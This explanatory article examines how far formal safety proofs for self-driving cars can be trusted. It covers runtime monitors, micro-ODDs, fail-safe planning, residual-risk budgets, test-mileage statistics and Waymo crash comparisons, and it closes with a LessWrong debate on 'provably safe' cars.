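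Remote help can also run short when many cars need it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars call for guidance at dead traffic lights, and that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. So many cars requested confirmation at once that the delays added to the gridlock, and city officials ordered the fleet off the road, according to the AI Incident Database's *Remote assistance and fleet management system*.

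If 500 cars request help at the same moment, 70 people are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last cars wait three and a half minutes for their turn. They may then reach another dead traffic light at the next junction and have to request help again. Operators can hire more staff, but they can't assume that requests will arrive independently, because a power cut, a flood or a large police operation affects many cars at once.

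## Can a car detect that an assumption has failed, and what can it do then?

A car can slow down or ask for help only after its software has detected a problem. To detect problems, a runtime monitor checks during the drive whether the proof's assumptions still hold. Some assumptions are easy to check, such as that the computer will respond in time. Others, such as that the road ahead has enough grip, may go untested until the car relies on them.

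### Deriving the checks from the proof

ModelPlex, a method built into the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the checks from the verified model, because engineers writing them by hand might leave one out. The prover starts with a formula that is true if the model could have moved from the previous measured state to the current one (Mitsch and Platzer, *ModelPlex*, 2016). It simplifies this formula as far as it can without any measurements. The result is a short list of equations and inequalities, which the car's computer checks against the measured values on every cycle. If every step since a safe start has passed, the proof covers the drive so far.

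Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a bouncing ball to show how a monitor exposes a false assumption. His model assumes the ball leaves the ground at the same speed it hit, and he proves that such a ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball loses speed when it bounces, so it violates the monitor's conditions even though it still stays below its starting height. An alarm therefore means the proof no longer applies, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that anything dangerous has happened.

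For a car that should be braking at a_min,brake or harder, a similar check is

v² − (v⁺)² ≥ 2 a_min,brake s

where v is the speed at the previous measurement, v⁺ (v plus) is the speed now, and s is the distance covered in between. Suppose the braking assumption is 0.8g and the car measures its speed every tenth of a second. If it starts at 25 m/s, it should be down to about 24.2 m/s at the next measurement. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it is still doing 24.7 m/s. The left side of the inequality is then about 15 and the right side 39, so the check fails.

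Real speed measurements contain errors, and a monitor with no tolerance would constantly raise false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include the expected errors in the model, so that only larger deviations trigger the alarm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors don't reveal the full state. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.2 m/s. The snow still triggers an alarm after a tenth of a second, because the speed is 0.5 m/s too high by then. With a friction coefficient of 0.72, the alarm takes about a quarter of a second.

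A companion tool, VeriPhy, turns the checks into machine code and proves each translation step correct. This protects against programming mistakes in the monitor, though the monitor still depends on the measurements it receives.

### Why the alarm can come too late

The check takes only a quarter of a second, but it can't assess braking until the car brakes. In the earlier example of a lorry broken down across the lane, the controller starts braking 39.8 m away. That is enough at 0.8g, but on the packed snow the car needs 106 m and hits the lorry at 71 km/h. The alarm is correct and almost immediate, but to stop in time the car needed to brake 66 m earlier, about 2.7 seconds before it did.

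Mitsch and Platzer note that the monitor that compares the last movement with the model can detect a deviation only after it has happened, when the system may already be unsafe. They add a prediction monitor, which checks whether any deviation up to a set size could make the next state unsafe and, if so, intervenes beforehand. Somebody has to set that size, and to protect the car in this example, the prediction monitor would have to allow for a friction coefficient as low as 0.3, the same lower bound the controller needed, and start braking 106 m from the lorry.

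A late alarm is more useful if the car has braking in reserve. Suppose the controller plans to stop at a comfortable 4 m/s² and starts braking 78 m from the lorry, but hot brakes deliver only 3 m/s² at the usual pressure. If the monitor detects this and the controller compensates within half a second, the car has 66 m left and needs about 4.2 m/s² to stop, which it can reach by pressing the brakes harder. The same alarm would not help on ice, because the tyres would already be at their limit.

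ModelPlex also derives a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the brakes or the motor. If the proof doesn't permit the command, the monitor replaces it with one it does. This works well against a bad planner because the monitor can catch a bad command before the car acts on it, but it can't check the road surface in advance this way.

### Switching to a different proof

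A car can also change its braking assumption before relying on it. To allow this, Koopman and colleagues divide the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the car is designed for, into small pieces called micro-ODDs, each with its own proof. Each micro-ODD strictly limits factors such as braking, slope and speed, and engineers can stage the worst case within those limits on a test track. One might cover only 54 to 56 mph (87 to 90 km/h) on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway. Another might cover every hill that could have ice on it, since a car should be cautious there whatever the exact slope. If events force the car outside the domain, it follows a defensive micro-ODD, which usually means stopping.

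During the drive, software tracks which micro-ODD applies and switches when conditions change. Splitting a micro-ODD in two is worthwhile only if the car can then drive noticeably closer to other traffic in common conditions, and only if it can tell the two apart. Telling them apart is the harder requirement. For example, separate proofs for wet asphalt and clear ice don't help if the car's camera can't distinguish them.

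Koopman and colleagues give the example of a bridge in near-freezing weather. Bridges often freeze before the road on either side because cold air also reaches them from below. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s on a dry motorway, 41 m behind another car. That is the safe distance in their table if the rear car can brake at 0.6g or more and the front car at up to 1g. The temperature is 1 °C and falling, and the map shows a bridge ahead. The micro-ODD for ice assumes that the rear car can brake at only 0.1g, and at this speed it requires a gap of 338 m.

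If the car switches when its wheels reach the bridge, its gap is suddenly 297 m too short. The proper response is to brake, but the car is already on the ice. The proof for ice doesn't cover this situation because it applies only when the car starts with a safe gap. The car therefore has to switch early enough to meet the new requirements before it reaches the bridge.

Slowing down is the practical way to do that. If both cars slow to 20 km/h, the required gap shrinks to 27 m. Braking gently, at 2 m/s², takes ten seconds and about 150 m of dry road. But a car doing 20 km/h on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Driving at 50 km/h would be less hazardous, but it would require a gap of 118 m, which other drivers would probably fill.

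The remaining uncertainty is about which micro-ODD applies. Koopman and colleagues want the software to start from a prior belief, based on things like temperature and recent rain, and update it as evidence comes in. Suppose one in 200 bridge crossings in this weather involves ice, and the camera wrongly reports 5 percent of icy bridges as dry. If it nearly always recognises a dry bridge correctly, the chance of ice after a "dry" report is

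(0.005 × 0.05) / (0.005 × 0.05 + 0.995) ≈ 1 in 4,000

A car that trusts the report and crosses at full speed relies on the wrong proof about once in 4,000 crossings. Most of those crossings end safely because the car doesn't have to brake hard on the bridge. But that is still a weak guarantee compared with a mathematical proof, and a better proof wouldn't improve it. Koopman and colleagues left the full mathematics of the switching for later work. Their scheme is mainly useful for helping engineers find the source of uncertainty so they can measure it.

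### Always keeping a way out

A group in Munich takes a different precaution, fail-safe planning, which is the basis of Pek's online verification. The car follows a planned path only while it also has a verified way to leave it. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car causes no collision as long as other road users obey traffic law.

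Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the steps:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The software computes every place that those road users could legally reach.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car can still escape. The time left until then is the time-to-react.
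4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe path that avoids all those places and ends in a safe state, such as standing still.
5. If this works, the car may follow the proposed path up to the time-to-react. If it doesn't, the car keeps to its previous verified path, including the fail-safe part.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In every later cycle it either receives a new verified path or still has the old one, so it always has a verified path to follow.

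A car can be clear of everything around it now and still be unable to avoid a crash two seconds later. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff therefore define the invariably safe set, the states from which a car can stay free of collisions forever. They start with a car standing still behind a stopped vehicle and work backwards in time, adding every state from which the car can reach a safe one without a collision. Computing the full set takes too long in traffic, so the software uses only states that certainly belong to it, those with enough distance to brake or to swerve into a free lane. This leaves out some safe states but never includes an unsafe one, provided the software's assumptions hold. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

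### What the Munich experiments found

The group's BMW tests consisted of 127 drives on a closed track, and the car avoided a collision in every one. In one test, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side as it accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy car. After seven seconds, the BMW switched to its fail-safe path and stopped just short of the dummy. In another test, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The hardest swerve, around a foam pedestrian, reached a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s².

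To find out how often the system would interfere in ordinary traffic, the researchers also recorded a person driving a 17 km route around Munich four times and ran the verification on the recordings. In the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes, 6,056 of the software's 6,157 checks succeeded, or 98.36 percent. Pek examined the other 101 by hand.

| Why the check failed | Number | Was the intervention justified? |
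|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The software lacked rules about right of way | 33 | No |
| The optimisation software failed to find a path | 14 | No |
| A vehicle left the mapped area to park | 7 | No |

Just over half of the interventions were unnecessary. The longest unnecessary one would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car from 49 to 32 km/h. Passengers would surely notice that, although Pek and Althoff think they might not. The checks came almost five times a second, so one event could cause several failures. The seven failures involving the parked vehicle, for example, all came from one situation. Most of the unnecessary interventions look fixable, since a third of all the failures happened because nobody had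 programmed the relevant traffic rules yet.

These results provide little evidence about slippery roads, because the planner used fixed acceleration limits and had no friction estimate. On the test track it could plan to brake at up to 4 m/s², which needs a friction coefficient of about 0.41. At that rate, a fail-safe path that stops the car from 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) is 19.5 m long. On packed snow with a coefficient of 0.3, the car would still be moving at 23 km/h after that distance. The swerve around the pedestrian needed a coefficient of about 0.49, so it would have failed on many wet roads.

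Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and the paper on invariably safe sets assumes redundant hardware and so ignores hardware faults. Pek reports that even on the test track, the car was up to 2.25 m from its planned position, which is more than the car's width. Enlarging the obstacles in the calculation can allow for such errors, but adding 2.25 m on every side would leave few usable paths in a city street.

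Fail-safe planning should help most when a sensor fails completely. The car has already stored a path that avoids everywhere other road users could legally go over the next few seconds, so it can follow that path to a stop without new information about them, though it still has to measure its own motion. If the sensor was missing a pedestrian before it failed, the stored path may run into that person.

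### When no action can prevent the crash

A car is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit something whatever it does. Thierry Fraichard of Inria, a French computing research institute, argues that a collision becomes unavoidable when the car enters such a state, which may be well before the impact. By definition, an invariably safe set contains no inevitable collision states. But the software computes the set from assumed braking limits, so if the road is more slippery than assumed, some of the states it labels safe are inevitable collision states.

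A car can enter one without breaking any RSS rule. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s on dry asphalt towards a lorry broken down in its lane, and traffic on both sides prevents it from swerving. Clear ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 covers the last 80 m before the lorry. The controller has detected the lorry but not the ice. With the values from the dry-road example, the safe distance to the stationary lorry is 57.5 m.

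| Distance to the lorry | What happens |
|---|---|
| 110 m | Last point at which immediate full braking would avoid the crash |
| 80 m | The tyres reach the ice |
| 57.5 m | RSS first requires a response |
| 45 m | The brakes act, and a monitor can measure how weak they are |
| 0 m | The car hits the lorry at 83 km/h |

To stop on 80 m of this ice, the car would have to reach it at 12.5 m/s or less. Slowing to that speed at 0.8g takes 30 m of dry road, so the last chance to brake is at 110 m. At that point the car is still on dry asphalt, its measured grip is excellent, and RSS doesn't require it to brake for another two seconds. Only information about the road ahead could have saved it, such as a camera detection of the ice or a report from an earlier car.

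Fraichard points out that a car can't rule out every inevitable collision state in practice, because that requires an accurate model of the future. If the software allows for everything other road users might do, the regions they could occupy grow until no safe path is left. The Munich group limits this growth by assuming legal behaviour. Fraichard settles for a weaker guarantee, passive motion safety, which means that if a collision happens, the car will be standing still. If everything that moves met this guarantee, there would be no collisions.

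### Is a stopped car safe?

Both approaches treat standing still as the safe state. Developers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that an automated car tries to reach when it can't continue its trip safely. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops and who is behind it.

Heavy rain can make a car stop in its lane by blinding its sensors with spray, but it also makes stopping there more dangerous. On a fast road, a driver approaching from behind at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.45 on the wet asphalt, needs 108 m to stop. If the spray hides the stopped car until it is 80 m away, the driver hits it at 57 km/h. The automated car still satisfies passive motion safety because it was stationary when hit, but its passengers can be injured.

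A stopped car can also float away in rising water, although the Waymo in Atlanta stood still in deep water. The best fallback for floods is probably to take the fleet off the road before the next storm, as Waymo did in San Francisco in November 2026 after several of its cars had stalled. A car in a depot doesn't need to find a safe place to stop, but this works only if the forecast is right.

The gridlock during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 also showed what can happen when many cars wait at once. Waiting at a dead traffic light is a cautious and reasonable choice for any one car, but a proof about one car doesn't cover the combined effect. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road, and each has to stop for five minutes once every 1,000 hours. On an ordinary day, about one car an hour stops, and traffic flows round it. A power cut can stop hundreds in the same few minutes,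 some of them at junctions that fire engines need to cross.

A car should therefore have other fallbacks, and the right one depends on what has failed. If it detects signs of ice ahead, it can slow down gently while it is still on dry road. If one of several sensors has failed, it may be able to drive slowly to a hard shoulder or a side street, as long as the remaining sensors have enough range for that speed. If the brakes are weak, an electric car can also slow down with its motor. A car that has lost all its forward sensors has to follow its stored path to a stop, even if that leaves it in a bad place. Each fallback relies on some part of the car still working, so engineers have to check that the failure that triggers a fallback doesn't also disable it.

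### Monitors with the same blind spot

A monitor can miss a failure if it uses the same measurements as the controller. Suppose a monitor calculates the car's deceleration from wheel speed, and the car brakes hard on ice at 25 m/s. The anti-lock system lets the wheels turn 16 percent more slowly than they would if they were rolling freely, so the wheel speed quickly drops by 4 m/s, nearly all of it from slip. If the monitor averages the deceleration since braking began, its estimate stays at or above 0.8g for about the first 0.6 seconds, even though the car is slowing at only 0.1g.

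An accelerometer doesn't have this error, but it is inaccurate on slopes. It registers the braking force from the tyres but not the pull of gravity, so on a 6 percent downhill slope it overstates the deceleration by about 0.06g. If that slope had the same ice, the accelerometer would read 0.1g when the car was slowing at only 0.04g. Comparing the two instruments can expose the wheel-speed error, and a map or a satellite measurement of speed can help correct for the slope.

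Missed objects are harder to detect. ModelPlex compares one measured state with the next, and if the sensing system has missed a lorry, neither state contains it, so every check passes until the impact. Fail-safe planning will also verify a path through an object that isn't in the description. In the Tesla crashes described earlier, the software meant to detect poor visibility often failed in the same glare and dust that hid the vehicles ahead. The perception checkers help because they go back to the raw lidar data, but dirt on the lidar can cause errors in both the checker and the main software at once.

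A car can test its sensors against objects whose positions it already knows, such as road signs listed on a high-definition map. Suppose the camera normally recognises a type of sign from 120 m away but today doesn't recognise any until 60 m. The monitor can then assume that the camera's useful range has halved, even if the images pass the software's quality check. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.45 and a half-second response time, the car has to stay below 75 km/h to be able to stop within 60 m. Road signs are large and reflective, so the camera may not detect a pedestrian in dark clothing until the car is much closer.

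## How large is the remaining risk, and how can it be measured?

No monitor catches every failed assumption, so some risk of a collision remains after engineers have verified the controller. They can bound this risk by estimating how often each of the proof's assumptions fails.

### From a proof to a probability

If a car can't cause a collision while every assumption holds, then whenever it does cause one, at least one assumption has failed. With the assumptions labelled A_1 to A_n,

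P(car causes a collision) ≤ P(A_1 fails) + … + P(A_n fails)

This is true even if the failures are related. A storm that breaks two assumptions at once is counted in two terms, which makes the limit too high.

The limit can be far too high, because most failures are harmless. For example, overestimating the car's grip is harmless unless the car has to brake hard. The budget below therefore includes how often each assumption matters and how often its failure ends in a collision. All the numbers are invented.

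| Assumption | When it matters | How often | Chance that it fails then | Chance of a collision if it fails | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Hard stop | Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sensing | Stationary obstacle in the lane | Once in 100 hours | 1 in 100,000 | Certain | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Road layout | Closed or altered road | Once in 20 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
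| Off-lane travel | Pass in the opposing lane | Once in 10 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is 3 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, or one in 3.3 million hours. Without the column for harmless failures, it would be one collision in about 17,000 hours, mostly because of misread layouts. If one in 100 collisions were fatal, the rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, three times the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set. Perfect knowledge of friction would remove only a sixth of the total.

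A real budget would need a line for every assumption in the proof, including working brakes and a computer that responds in time.

### Which numbers can engineers estimate?

How often each situation arises is easiest to measure, since a fleet can log its hard stops, roadworks and passes. The chance that an assumption fails is harder to estimate. For sensing, engineers can use recorded drives and staged tests. For layout, they can send cars past known roadworks and check which lanes the software treats as open. For off-lane travel, they can measure how fast oncoming drivers go and how hard they brake, although drivers who never brake will be rare in any sample.

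The friction assumption is hard to test because a car can measure how much grip it has only by using it. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At 30 mph, that is 1.7 million hours, which would include about 1,700 hard stops at the rate in the budget. To be 95 percent sure that the assumption fails in fewer than one hard stop in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 hard stops without a failure, which would take about four and a half years at that mileage. Testing on a track is quicker, but engineers choose the track's surfaces, so the results may not show how often the assumption fails on public roads.

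Testing the friction estimate at random moments would be quicker still, but it could give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the estimate is too high 0.01 percent of the time, always during storms, and storms make up 1 percent of driving hours. The estimate is then wrong in 1 percent of storm driving. If cars also need hard stops ten times as often in storms, the friction line rises from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, which is more than the whole original budget.

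A shared cause can therefore make a calculation badly wrong when engineers multiply risks, as they do for redundant sensors, but not when they add them. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), a paper by BMW and partners, gives two more examples of shared causes. Rain shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. If a car is designed to brake to a halt when its steering control fails, a slippery road can both cause that failure and weaken the braking.

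### Why driving alone can't confirm a very low rate

An operator could skip the budget and simply count accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a short lemma that shows the problem with this. If the chance of an accident in any one hour is p, and p is below 0.1, then the chance of driving 1/p hours without an accident is

(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e⁻² ≈ 13.5 percent

If a car has probability p of a fatal accident in each hour of driving, its chance of driving 1/p hours without one is about 37 percent when p is very small. With a target of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, 1/p is a billion hours, which at 30 mph is the 30 billion miles mentioned earlier. A car that just misses the target would still have more than a one-in-three chance of completing that test without a fatal accident, the same result as a car that never has one.

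*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula for the required distance as −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable accident rate and α is the chance of wrongly passing a car that exceeds it. For α = 5 percent, the test needs about three billion hours, or 90 billion miles, without a fatal accident. That would take 450 years at Waymo's pace in spring 2026. If an accident happens during the test, the developer can't make up for it by driving further, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe car.

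Simulation can supply the miles, but the simulator must correctly model how people react. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine one that correctly predicts the accident rate for one version of the driving software. A new version has a one in 100 million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the simulated drivers don't react as real ones would, the simulator never shows the accident, even though it was accurate for the old version. Counting the times a safety driver has to take over provides more data, but the researchers doubt that near-accidents predict the rare, difficult cases.

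### Testing the parts separately

Testing the parts separately takes less driving because some of the events involved are much more common than crashes. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, show how this works for a car that drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road and has to brake for stationary objects:

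collisions per km = objects per km × chance of not braking in time

The first factor can be estimated from road statistics and the second from tests of the sensing system. As the car approaches an object, the system estimates the distance several times, and the car fails to brake in time only if every estimate is too long. The researchers use the smallest chance of error among the individual estimates as an upper limit on the chance of this failure, which holds however the errors are related. They don't multiply the chances, because one cause could make all the estimates too long.

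In one example, there is fewer than one object per 100 km and the chance of a late reaction is below one in 1,000, so there is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If each of the two estimates has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

They calculate that about 16,000 sensing tests and 26,500 km of road data would be enough to show, with 90 percent confidence, that a car meets a stricter target of one collision per million km. This assumes that the true rates of objects and of late reactions are half what the target allows. Showing the same thing by test driving alone would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

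The saving depends on staging the tests, because at the calculation's rate of one object every 2,000 km, a car would have to drive 32 million km to come across 16,000 of them. The reliability of the result therefore depends on how closely the staged objects match real ones. The method also assumes that friction is constant and known, and that unnecessary braking is harmless. If the car also lacked the grip it needed in one stop out of 1,000, the limit in the first example would double.

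Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, take the RSS proof as their starting point. The authors, engineers at Intel and Mobileye, assume that RSS prevents planning errors and calculate how often sensing errors would still cause severe collisions on German motorways:

collisions per hour = severe misses per hour × share of time when a miss would cause a collision

The second factor comes from HighD, a dataset of 150 hours of motorway traffic filmed by drones. Cars were at risk about 20 percent of the time, meaning that the vehicle ahead was braking or the gap could close within five seconds. Human drivers on German motorways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. To match them, an automated car could have at most about one severe miss in 26,000 hours.

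Oboril and colleagues then tested PointPillars, a lidar object detector from academic research, on 1.4 hours of recordings published by Lyft. It had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They count every frame as a separate error, which gives one severe collision every 25 minutes. Counting each miss once would give one every 2.3 hours.

We can't infer much about real automated cars from either figure. Oboril and colleagues chose the detector only to illustrate the method, and they expect a car with several kinds of sensor to do far better. Three misses are also too few for a reliable rate, and the recordings weren't made on motorways. More fundamentally, the formula treats misses and dangerous situations as independent, even though spray on a wet motorway can hide the lorry ahead just when its driver is braking.

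### BMW's method

Werling and colleagues' framework can include such connections. BMW used it to develop and gain approval for Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. The paper explains the method with made-up numbers. In its main example, a vehicle in the next lane sticks out into the car's path.

1. Fleet data shows how fast cars are going when this happens, how far the other vehicle sticks out and at what angle.
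2. Engineers stage the scene 1,000 times on a test track and record when each of three sensor systems detects the vehicle, if at all.
3. They build a network of probabilities that shows which quantities affect which. For example, a higher speed goes with a shorter detection distance.
4. A computer draws 100,000 random cases from the network and calculates the impact speed and the chance of a severe injury in each.

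The average chance of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, seven times the human rate in the example, and that human rate covers all kinds of accident. The simulation also showed that the car's speed mattered most and that more accurate control would hardly help. The engineers in the example therefore limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it. Identifying which factors matter is a better use of the method than estimating the risk, because those findings would probably hold despite moderate errors in the inputs.

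Another example shows how much the method relies on independence. Three sensors miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's failure rate as (misses + 1) / (tests + 2), so that a sensor with no misses doesn't count as perfect. If the errors are independent, a majority vote fails about once in 90,000 encounters. But if something blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 1,000, the vote fails about 90 times as often, and a 1,000-encounter test has a 37 percent chance of including no such encounter.

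The blocked-lane example also assumes that the car always brakes at 7 m/s², so the risk figure leaves out uncertain friction. The traffic-jam system in the paper avoids much of the friction and layout risk by leaving rain and roadworks to a human driver, which a robotaxi can't do because it has no driver.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

These methods cover only the hazards engineers have thought of. Werling and colleagues know of no way to make sure a list of hazards is complete.

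ISO 21448, published in 2022, requires developers to set a limit on residual risk and show that the combined risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios stays within it. For unknown scenarios, it recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. After release, developers must keep monitoring the cars and check whether their original risk estimate was right. The standard's annexes include Vaicenavicius and colleagues' method. Under the annexes, developers may also count redundancy in their favour if they analyse whether the redundant parts are independent. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and found that none could fully replace it.

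Test driving can give a rough idea of how much is still unknown. Suppose engineers have logged 5,000 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and 100 of the events are each the only one of their kind. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate then gives a chance of about 100/5,000, or 2 percent, that the next unusual event will be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the events, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds will be.

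UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition came out in 2023, requires developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe where it will operate. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test mileage.

It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold on the road. For the invented budget, one indicator could be the share of hard stops in which a car had less grip than assumed. If that share rises above one in 10,000, the operator knows the friction claim is wrong, even if no car has crashed. Such indicators suit a verified controller well because its proof already lists the assumptions to measure.

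### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo has the most crash data for driverless cars. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In five metropolitan areas, they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (841 fewer), and in 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (about three instead of 58). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

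Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage in the areas where its cars drive. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes by 32 percent, according to Clubic. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 76 percent instead of 82. The comparison leaves out freeways. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that Waymo acknowledges that these areas get almost no snow and that it can't account for every difference, such as the time of day.

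The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of US car insurers, made an independent comparison using less data. Its researchers reviewed 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles, Carrier Management (2026) reports. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

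| Type of crash | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | – | 68% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Serious or fatal injury | 95% fewer | – |
| Injury, at an intersection | 96% fewer | – |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer | – |
| Single vehicle | – | 85% fewer |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | – | 91% fewer |

With only 64 crashes, random variation alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. The results also varied by city. Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, but a slightly higher crash rate in Austin, where the sample was small (Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026)). Streetsblog USA (2026) cautions that the city figures may partly reflect differences in which crashes people report to the police.

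Some critics argue that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Koopman argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and traffic jams. Both criticisms appear in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Streetsblog USA considers human drivers far too low a standard.

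Insurance claims largely answer the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the latest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent. Koopman's criticism is harder to answer with statistics like these, because they don't include cars that block a fire engine or enter a closed lane without hitting anything.

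There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, but the evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes is much weaker. Clubic notes that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers at the national average would have had only three or four over Waymo's total distance. At 30 mph, that distance takes about nine million hours to drive. Even with no fatal crashes in that time, the record would show only that they happen less than once in three million hours. The target in the RSS paper is over 300 times stricter.

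### Can crash records show which assumption failed?

The published comparisons sort crashes by type, such as rear-end or turning collisions, not by cause. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers between 2021 and 2024. This approach doesn't need mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs. The review described earlier, which found a perception failure in each of four fatal crashes, comes closer to sorting by cause. But it covered very few crashes, and investigators had studied each in detail.

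Crash type is a poor guide to cause. If an automated car runs into the back of a lorry, it may have overestimated its grip, failed to detect the lorry or placed the lorry in the wrong lane. To tell these causes apart, investigators need to know what the controller assumed at the time.

| Failure | Information that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Friction | The braking the car planned, the braking it achieved and the state of the brakes |
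| Sensing | The raw sensor data and the list of objects the controller received |
| Road layout | The lanes and priorities the controller used, and the real ones |
| Off-lane travel | Why the car left its lane, and what it assumed about other drivers |

Federal crash reports rarely contain this information. They do include many trivial collisions, because the rules count any physical contact. In 43 percent of Waymo's collisions, the impact changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph, according to *Data*, an article on the Tucson.com news site about Waymo's record in Phoenix. David Harkey, president of IIHS, says the current system isn't good enough to track a large-scale expansion, Infobae reports. His researchers had to read the written description of each crash to judge whether it was police-reportable, which won't be practical for a much larger fleet.

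The Waymos in the IIHS study were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human-driven cars, so they probably don't often brake hard in front of other traffic for objects that aren't there. But the crash rates are little help in measuring the risk from slippery roads, because the cars drove in places with almost no snow. The rates also don't reflect the layout errors behind Waymo's freeway recalls, because those errors caused no reported collisions.

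None of these figures measures the safety of a verified controller, and a low crash rate doesn't show which of a proof's assumptions Waymo's cars would satisfy. Crash counts that ignore fault include collisions outside the RSS guarantee. In September 2025, for instance, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

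## Who is responsible when the rules were correct and the car still crashed?

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, wrote a post on the online forum LessWrong in 2024 answering critics who thought formal proofs had no practical use for machines that share the physical world with unpredictable people. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, he proposed combining an operating-system kernel proved free of certain software faults, RSS as the driving rules, and sensors with known failure rates. If other road users obeyed the law, he wrote, RSS cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

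Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this was obviously false. The road might be more slippery than the car estimates. The software might misread the road layout even if all the sensors are accurate. Or an obstruction might force cars to drive outside the road for a few metres.

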